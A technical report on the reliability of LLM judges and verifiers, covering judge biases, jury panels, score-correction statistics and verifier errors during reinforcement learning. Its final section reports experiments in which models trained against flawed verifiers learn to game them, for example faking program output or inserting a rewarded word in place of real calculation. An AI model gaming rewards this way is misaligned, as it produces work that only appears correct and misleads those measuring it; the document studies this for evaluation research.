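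Even within one task, an average can hide a weak spot. When Peng and colleagues tested rubric judging, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 83.0% on coding agents' work. It scored between 86% and 88% on criteria about the result, the agent's planning and the project's rules, but only 72.1% on criteria about the agent's use of tools. A team checking whether agents used their tools properly would be relying on the judge in the category where it was least accurate.

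### Position in the prompt

To measure position bias, an evaluator shows the judge the same two responses in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge changes its choice. The position bias in the table above measures only whether one position wins more often overall, so it can miss flips that cancel out. Suppose a judge picks whichever response is shown first on 10 of 100 pairs, whichever is shown second on another 10, and the same response in both orders on the rest. Its flip rate is 20%, but its position bias is zero.

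In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders on 65% of pairs, and an early version of Claude did so on 24%. The 2026 judges were more consistent, but Norman and colleagues gave them pairs that were easier to tell apart. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the pairs are harder to judge. GPT-4o mini's flip rate was 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench.

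The same judge model can favour the first response on one task and the second on another. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that GPT-4o mini usually chose the first response on 21 of 29 questions. When *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 329 comparisons, and it favoured the second summary in 273 of these and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second in 794 of 908 such comparisons and the first in only one, although its position bias on MT-Bench was just 4.1 points. An evaluator therefore has to measure position bias on the task at hand.

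Zheng and colleagues ask the judge about each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes, which doubles the number of requests. With a large set of pairs, the evaluator can instead randomize the order, so that the bias mostly cancels out of the score, although single verdicts remain unreliable.

Swapping the order of two responses reveals position bias because nothing else changes. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), position is an exception in this respect, and the judge's verdicts alone can't show the size of other biases that depend on the responses themselves. For example, a judge that usually picks the longer response may be biased toward length, or the longer responses may be better. Distinguishing between these explanations requires outside information, such as human scores or responses altered in a known way.

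### Length, similar models and repeated runs

Zheng and colleagues tested judge models for length bias. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new version in front of the old one. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list with every point repeated. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

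Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which suggests current judges have little general preference for longer responses. They caution that they used only one prompt and one measure of length. A correlation across ordinary responses is also weaker evidence about padding than the repeated-list test, because it doesn't hold the content constant. A judge could reward padding in some answers and punish it in others, and the two effects would cancel out in the correlation.

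It is harder to measure whether a judge prefers its own responses. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and people gave each model. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude's was 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited, so Zheng and colleagues did not conclude whether judges prefer their own responses. A controlled test would require rewriting a response in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

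*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) measures a wider preference for models from the judge's own family, meaning the same developer or line. It defines this preference as overconfidence. If a judge gives responses from its own family an average 80% chance of winning, and people prefer them only 70% of the time, the judge is overconfident by 10 percentage points. The evaluator can adjust the judge's probabilities for those responses, but this requires human preferences on enough responses from each family, which a small team may not have.

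Judges also change their verdicts when they compare the same responses again. Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, to compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The verdict never changed on about a third of the questions, but on 28% of the questions, more than 20% of the verdicts differed from the most common one.

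These figures probably overstate the randomness in a typical evaluation. Yagubyan chose responses of nearly equal quality and used a temperature of 1, which makes a model's output more varied. The order of the responses also varied between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the changes. At a temperature of 0, verdicts still changed, but less often. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

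Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict from all 50 runs. A stable verdict can still be wrong. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the largest position bias, with one position winning 69% of the verdicts.

### What a reference answer or a rubric changes

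If the judge marks one response at a time against a reference answer or a criterion, it can't show position bias between two responses by favouring the one it read first.

A reference answer also makes a judge less likely to accept a persuasive mistake. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 cases. Asking it to solve the problem first reduced the errors to 6, but it often copied the mistake from the answers it was grading. The errors fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate request and then received its own solution as a reference.

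This seems to conflict with Krumdick and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's own answers barely helped it as references. But a judge's own answer helps only if it is right, and they tested GPT-4o on questions it couldn't answer. GPT-4 could solve at least some of Zheng's problems before it was shown a wrong solution.

References and rubrics do less to reduce the other biases. A response earns no credit for padding when a judge compares it with a short reference, but a rubric can deliberately reward length, as HealthBench does when it gives points for completeness. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that their judges favoured their own responses when matching them to references. That result may not carry over to rubrics, because a criterion such as "showed empathy" leaves more room for taste. Verdicts can still change between runs, and a judge can misread a criterion the same way every time.

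### Models stronger than the judge

An evaluator often wants to test a new model that is better than any available judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Variation in Verification*. They had each of 15 models grade answers from all 15, including its own, without reference answers. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts, and all had known answers, so the researchers could check every verdict.

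Judges recognised most correct answers, whichever model had written them, but how often they rejected wrong answers depended on the model. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The researchers compared the models on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the strong model's errors didn't simply come from harder questions.

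This happens because weak and strong models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible slips. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its solution looks sound even though the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues had another model examine the solutions, and it found fewer surface errors in those from stronger models.

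A judge that accepts most wrong answers can hide almost all of a strong model's progress. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 83% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 92.6% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 83%). A new version that is right 90% of the time scores 93.8%. The new version makes half as many mistakes, but its score is only 1.2 points higher.

Using a stronger judge has limited benefit on the hardest problems. Balanced accuracy on hard mathematics levelled off at around 65%, even as the judges became better at mathematics. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. The judge had made such a mistake in 39.1% of false rejections on one set of hard problems.

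The models in these tests are old, and the exact percentages will differ for current ones. The pattern also held for a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and for other prompts. Zhou and colleagues studied judges that had no reference answers, so their results are a reason to give the judge one when testing strong models.

### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, a team might ask several and take a majority vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed this, using a panel of different models in place of one large judge. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives the idea a mathematical basis. If each voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, a larger jury is more often right. Nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority verdict on a yes-or-no question about 90% of the time.

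In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether the votes of a panel of judge models are independent. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read two statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

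All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If they had made their errors independently, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

To measure how far the judges' errors coincide, Kohli recorded a 1 for each item a judge got wrong and a 0 for each one it got right. The correlation between two judges' lists is 1 if they make exactly the same errors and 0 if one judge's errors reveal nothing about the other's. The average over all pairs of judges is r. A panel of n judges then has an effective number of votes equal to:

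n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each judge's errors have variance v, the average error of m independent judges has variance v/m. For n judges whose errors have pairwise correlation r, the variance is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), because each judge shares some of its error with the other n − 1. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes.

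On RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one is known to be better, the average correlation was 0.44. The nine judges therefore had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 effective votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would have only 2.24, and no number of judges could exceed 1 / 0.44, or 2.27.

The panel did no better than its best member on most of the tests:

| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted accuracy if independent |
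|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, relations between statements | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI, the same task with other texts | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI, choosing the likelier explanation | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench, choosing the better response | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. On MNLI, the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more alike than pairs from different families. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, but this recovered little of the lost accuracy.

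Some of this correlation could come from ambiguous items where the human majority was doubtful. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. People's errors also coincide, though less, and Kohli estimated that ten human labels amount to between four and six effective votes.

The results cover short classification and preference tasks, and judges may be more independent on other tasks. Peng and colleagues found modest error overlap among three leading judges on rubric criteria, which suggests a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.25. At that correlation, nine judges would provide 3 to 3.5 effective votes.

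A panel is still useful when a team doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli could identify the best judge only by checking all of them against the human labels. In the work on juries, panels did better than a typical single judge, which is consistent with Kohli's results. Adding eight other judges gains little if a team has enough human labels to choose the best one. Without enough labels, a team can't tell whether the panel's verdicts are right from how much the judges agree.

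### Checks before relying on a judge

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of tests for any judge. A team should report kappa alongside raw agreement, swap the order of responses, and run the judge at least three times at temperature 0. It should also use at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness. These tests can rule out a bad judge, but they can't show how well a judge that passes will do on a new task. To find that out, people have to grade a sample of the responses the team wants to evaluate.

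The graders should work without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the models. In the MT-Bench experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own, and people were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. GPT-4 may have been right in many of those cases, but graders who see the judge's opinion first will inflate its measured agreement with people. At least two people should grade some of the same responses, so the team knows how often people agree on this task.

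The team should use the sample to calculate how often the judge rejects correct responses and how often it accepts wrong ones. The second rate is reliable only if the sample contains enough wrong responses. With 50 of them, a measured specificity of 90% (the judge rejects 90% of wrong responses) has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the model under test is right 90% of the time, finding 50 wrong responses means grading about 500. The judge's errors still affect the score after they are measured, and correcting for them statistically is a separate step.

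The team should calculate both error rates separately for each model family, including the judge's own. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of one family's bad responses and 20% of another's favours the second, even if its overall accuracy is high. The team should also calculate the rates separately for strong and weak models, because a judge that catches a weak model's mistakes may miss a strong one's.

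These figures apply only to the version of the judge the team tested. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without announcing it. A team can avoid this by downloading a judge and keeping a copy, or reduce the risk by using a dated version from the provider. The team should also keep the prompt and settings fixed and save the human-graded sample. If the judge has to change, the team can run the new one on the same sample, then use it to regrade the old responses before comparing them with new ones.

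## Whether a judge's errors can be corrected in the reported score

A score can be accurate even if many of the judge's verdicts are wrong, if the evaluator knows how often the judge errs in each direction and corrects for it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a correction. People and the judge both grade a calibration set to estimate the judge's recall and specificity. The judge then grades a much larger test set alone, and the evaluator uses the two rates to adjust the resulting score.

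### The correction formula

Let θ be the model's true accuracy, q₁ the judge's recall and q₀ its specificity. The judge accepts a correct response with probability q₁ and a wrong one with probability 1 − q₀. The share of responses it accepts, p, is therefore on average:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

The evaluator knows p and wants θ, so the last step is to solve for it:

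θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Lee and colleagues use a judge with q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9 as an example, so p = 0.6θ + 0.3. A model with a true accuracy of 60% gets a raw score of 66%, and one with 70% gets 72%, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to six. At a true accuracy of 75%, false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. The raw score is too high for any model below that level and too low for any model above it. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time scores only 84%. The formula recovers the true accuracy from the raw score. For the first model, it gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 60%.

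The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts wrong responses as often as correct ones. The raw gap between two models' scores is the true gap multiplied by J. At J = 0, the judge's verdicts contain no information about accuracy, and the correction formula divides by zero. A reference answer can raise J a lot. In Han and colleagues' test on solar-cell questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had a J of about 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.58 without it.

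### How many responses people must grade

The corrected score has three sources of random error. The test set is a sample of n responses, the evaluator estimates specificity from m₀ wrong responses in the calibration set, and recall comes from m₁ correct ones. Its variance is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Running the judge on more responses reduces only the first term, and the other two shrink only when people grade more responses. Dividing by J² also widens the confidence interval, especially when the judge is weak. The interval is 1.7 times as wide at J = 0.6 as it would be without the division, and five times as wide at J = 0.2.

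Lee and colleagues estimate that, with the same judge and an unlimited test set, about 200 calibration responses are enough for a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. But their example has a raw score of 30%, which corrects to a true accuracy of zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, the variance formula gives an interval of about 17 points with 200 calibration responses, half of them correct and half wrong. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 560 calibration responses.

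The best mix of correct and wrong responses in the calibration set depends on the judge and the model. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, such as ten of each, and then calculate which mix gives the narrowest interval. If the judge accepts most of the test responses, the calibration set should include more correct responses, because mistakes on those affect the score most. A team can choose the mix only if it has a stock of responses that someone has already graded.

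Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' responses. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same pairs, and a random 10% of them served as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

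A team that has people grade 200 responses could also ignore the judge and report the human score. For the model with 60% accuracy, the human score has an interval about 14 points wide, compared with 17 for the corrected judge score. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than human grading alone. With a large calibration set, an unlimited test set and a judge whose recall and specificity are both 90%, it is more precise if the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. If both rates are 85%, human grading alone is always more precise. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on human grading alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

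### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen formula makes poor use of the human grades. It includes the judge's two error rates from the calibration set but leaves out the share of responses that people marked correct. If the calibration set is a random sample of the responses under test, that share is itself an estimate of the model's accuracy.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023, corrects the judge's score using a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have scored. The evaluator measures how far the judge's score is from the human score on that set, then adjusts the judge's test score by the same amount. For example, if people accept 61% of the calibration responses and the judge accepts 68%, the judge's score is 7 percentage points too high. If the judge accepts 66% of the test set, the PPI estimate is 59%. The evaluator doesn't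 need to know the judge's recall or specificity.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

θ = human score on calibration set + λ × (judge's score on test set − judge's score on calibration set)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and 0 gives the human score alone. The evaluator estimates the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. For the judge in the example and a very large test set, that λ is about 0.64, and the estimate becomes 61% + 0.64 × (66% − 68%), or 59.7%. The best λ approaches zero as J does, so a useless judge has almost no influence on the result.

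The following table compares the methods for a model with 60% accuracy. It assumes q₀ = 0.7, q₁ = 0.9, 200 randomly chosen responses graded by people, and an unlimited number graded by the judge.

| Method | Approximate width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 17.2 points |
| Human grades alone | 13.6 points |
| PPI | 11.6 points |
| PPI++ | 10.6 points |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is better than chance but imperfect. Their proof assumes that the calibration and test responses come from the same distribution. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, a random 10% of which formed the calibration set. The average 90% interval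 for Claude's win rate was 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, out of a possible 100, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++.

Even so, the judges seem to have contributed little. The calibration sets had only 41 to 49 human votes, which alone would give a standard interval about 23 to 26 points wide. PPI++ is the better correction on this evidence, but its benefit is limited by how informative the judge's verdicts are.

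### Different error rates for different models

The main objection to correcting scores is that a judge's two error rates vary with what it is judging. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss far more of a strong model's mistakes than a weak model's, and style or subject can also affect these rates. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini had an estimated J of 0.43 for Claude against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.14 for Claude against Qwen3-235B. Some of that difference could be chance, because the calibration sets were small.

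If a judge's error rates differ between two models, its scores can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct responses from both models, but rejects 90% of the first model's wrong responses and only 70% of the second's.

| | True accuracy | Specificity | Raw score | Corrected with the first model's rates | Corrected with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 0.9 | 58% | 60% | 60% |
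| Second model | 55% | 0.7 | 63% | 66% | 55% |

The second model is 5 points behind but appears 5 points ahead. If the evaluator measures the judge's error rates only on the first model and uses them to correct both scores, the second model's false lead grows to about 6 points. Sharing one calibration set this way can never fix a wrong ranking, because it divides the raw gap by J, which makes the gap larger and keeps its sign.

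A judge can agree with people on most answers and still rank two models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 90% agreement can score one model up to 10 points too high and another up to 10 points too low. Unless the evaluator knows more about the judge's errors, a raw ranking of two models is therefore certain only if their scores differ by more than 20 points.

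In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, whose answer key gave the models' true accuracies. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. In the shared design, Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates only from Qwen's responses, as if Gemma were a new model that nobody had graded yet.

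The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
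| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but shared calibration put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded the true difference. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses and only 75% of Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal, with an estimate of −21.8 points. Separate calibration removed this overconfidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval was then more than 100 points wide. The PPI++ estimate had the right sign but greatly overstated Gemma's lead.

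PPI++ used the same number of human grades as the shared design, but Fiedler split them between the two models, so each model had half as many. The separate Rogan-Gladen correction used twice as many grades as PPI++.

An evaluator can check whether shared calibration is suitable by comparing J across models. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when grading Gemma and 0.38 when grading Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. But the check can miss a problem. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference small enough to be chance, yet shared calibration still reported a confident lead for Qwen when the two models were almost tied. The check also requires people to grade some responses from every model, which removes much of the saving from shared calibration.

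A raw comparison between two models can be right by luck even when both scores are wrong. On law questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 33.4%, but Mistral Large accepted 72.3% of its responses. The judge overstated Qwen's accuracy by about the same amount, so the raw lead of 2.5 points between the two models was close to the true lead of 2.6. The lead alone doesn't show that both raw scores were more than twice the true values. PPI++ estimated Gemma's accuracy at 36.7%.

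These judges had no reference answers, and their J was often low, so the errors are probably larger than in answer matching. Fiedler advises evaluators to report recall, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and to state whether the models shared a calibration set. If J is low or differs between models, he recommends a weaker claim, and he warns against picking whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

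A judge's error rates can also vary within one model's responses. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another estimator that accounts for the judge's error rates and can treat different kinds of output separately. The Rogan-Gladen approach needs enough human grades for each group, so a small team can use only a few groups.

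### Calibration responses that differ from the test

Teams often grade a calibration set once and keep using it while the test responses change. Lee and colleagues argue that this is a reason to prefer Rogan-Gladen, despite its wider intervals. Its formula depends only on the judge's recall and specificity, whereas PPI depends on the judge's average error, which changes with the share of correct responses.

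Suppose the model was right on 60% of the calibration set but is right on 80% of the test set. The judge, still with q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9, marks 66% of the calibration answers and 78% of the test answers correct. PPI subtracts the 6-point overestimate found in calibration and gives 72%, which is 8 points too low. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 80%. Of the five estimators Lee and colleagues compared in simulations, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased under this kind of shift.

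The result holds only if the judge's recall and specificity stay the same when accuracy changes. This assumption may be reasonable when one model answers several batches of similar questions. It is much less likely to hold when accuracy has risen because the team is testing a better model, whose remaining mistakes may be harder to see. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style and the type of prompt could also break the assumption.

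PPI++ has the same problem when the calibration set comes from another model. Fiedler shows that its score is then unbiased only if λ equals 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan-Gladen estimate and just as sensitive to a change in the judge's error rates. It is safer to have people grade a random sample of responses from the model being scored and use PPI++ with those grades.

### The limit on saved human labels

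If every new model needs its own human grades, the judge's value lies in how many it saves. Dorner and colleagues proved that the saving has a ceiling. They compare the variance of the human score with that of a score that also uses the judge. If the second variance is half the first, the judge has doubled the value of each human grade, and the team needs only half as many. For any unbiased method, this factor is at most:

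1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human grades across responses, both coded as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". The formula gives the limit when the judge grades an unlimited number of responses, and PPI++ with the best λ reaches it. In the earlier example, ρ² is about 0.385 and the factor is 1.6, so 200 human grades are worth about 325.

Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test is right. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2, so a team that would need 1,000 human grades without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

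The reason is easiest to see with a strong model. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 responses are wrong and the judge agrees with people on 90%, so the judge also makes 100 errors. At best, it rejects all 100 wrong responses and 100 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken and the factor is 1.8. Other judges with the same agreement rate are less useful. A judge that accepted a random 90% of this model's responses would get the average score exactly right and agree with people on 82% of the responses, but it would save no labels because its verdicts would be unrelated to which responses were correct.

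Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings factor on MMLU, using each judge's own answers instead of the key, and on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. The factor was below 2 in nearly every case, even for some models weaker than the judge, and was often much lower on MMLU. The exceptions were leading models judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor somewhat, but it remained below 2 when the model under test was stronger than the judge.

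The theorem assumes that people grade a random sample. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each can reduce the human grading needed somewhat further, though in the paper's tests of the strongest models, adding a judge to this sampling rarely gained more than a factor of two. The proof also covers any other imperfect grader, including crowd workers hired in place of experts.

The limit of 2 no longer applies when judging is much easier than answering, as it often is when the judge has a reference answer. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit for PPI of 2/ε, where ε is the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the model's. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could therefore reduce the number of human grades needed by a factor of up to 20.

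## Whether a verifier still works when models are trained against it

A false acceptance on a benchmark makes one score slightly too high. If a developer uses the same verifier to train a model, the model can learn to produce more of the wrong responses that the verifier accepts. The error rate measured before training may then be far too low, because training has changed the responses that the verifier marks.

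Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on prompts with checkable answers. The model generates several responses to each prompt, and a verifier gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the response and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.

### How one wrong verdict changes a model

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for its group, which is all the responses to the same prompt. The result is the response's advantage:

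(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a hard problem, and the verifier accepts one of them. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. A perfect verifier would have given all four a reward of 0, and the model would have learned nothing. Because of the error, the model learns to write more responses like the accepted one.

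How much a verifier's errors damage training depends on whether the model can exploit the same error on other prompts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors are equally likely for all correct responses, and equally likely for all wrong ones, regardless of the prompt or wording. Systematic errors depend on the prompt or the response, as when a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word. A model can learn to use that word, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

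*Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, concludes that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a false acceptance that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or destroy its ability.

### Random errors

The average reward for a correct response minus the average for a wrong one is Youden's J, the same factor that shrinks the gap between two models' scores. If J is positive, the model should improve, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is 0, it should learn nothing, and if J is negative, it should get worse.

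In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), one of the studies in the synthesis, Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions (J = 0.2). *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% after training without reversals. With the rewards reversed on half the questions (J = 0), the model failed to learn.

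Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026) supports the same view for code. When they reversed every verdict in up to 15% of groups, the best score stayed within 2 points of the run without errors. However, the synthesis also reports that reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and that training with a 4-billion-parameter judge model as the verifier levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge.

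Random errors can also do more than delay learning. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4. In another experiment, random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, so a model that learned slowly could not catch up. Most developers also have a fixed budget, so they could face the same problem.

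### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested how systematic verifier errors affect training, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They planted one kind of error at a time in the verifier and trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, against it. They used an unaltered copy of the verifier to track each model's true accuracy throughout training. Both models started with about 20% of the sums right and reached about 90% when the verifier had no errors.

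| Error planted in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses random verdicts | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct one | Plateau below normal accuracy |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau below normal accuracy |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

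False rejections did less harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then learned arithmetic. But a model can't avoid false rejections if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, because it then gets no useful signal for that subject.

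*Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracy of 85.6% with an exact verifier, 64.3% when the planted word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly calculated as before. Nearly every response earned the full reward, so the reward did little to improve its calculations. With "python", the model wrote text that looked like a program and then made up the program's output. It stopped calculating because a real calculation sometimes contains an error and earns nothing, while the imitation program always earned the reward.

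Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from two measurements on the untrained model, how often a pattern appears in its responses and the pattern's conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that responses with the pattern would have if the exact verifier gave the rewards, so it is positive if those responses tend to be better than the others. They tested this on a range of three-token phrases. Rewarding a phrase led to collapse if the phrase was common and had a negative conditional advantage. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before they did any damage.

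An error rate measured before training does not reliably predict these outcomes. In the experiment with near misses, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and progress stalled. The researchers then halved the range, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but true accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low. A numeric tolerance that barely changes a benchmark score could therefore do harm in training.

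Occasionally using an exact verifier during training helps with some of these errors. Using it in one step out of ten was enough for models that would otherwise have plateaued to keep improving after a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it in half of the steps. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working. The method also requires an exact verifier, which developers often lack.

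### More accurate verifiers as rewards

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors deliberately, whereas Huang and colleagues trained models with ordinary verifiers and got both a clear improvement and a failure. Training Qwen2.5-7B with the rule-based Math-Verify raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0. Training it instead with a hybrid verifier, in which a small DeepSeek model reviewed the responses Math-Verify had rejected, raised the average to 57.3 but took 25.7% more time. The hybrid's gain over rules alone was larger, at 3.6 points, in general science, where rules reject more correct answers.

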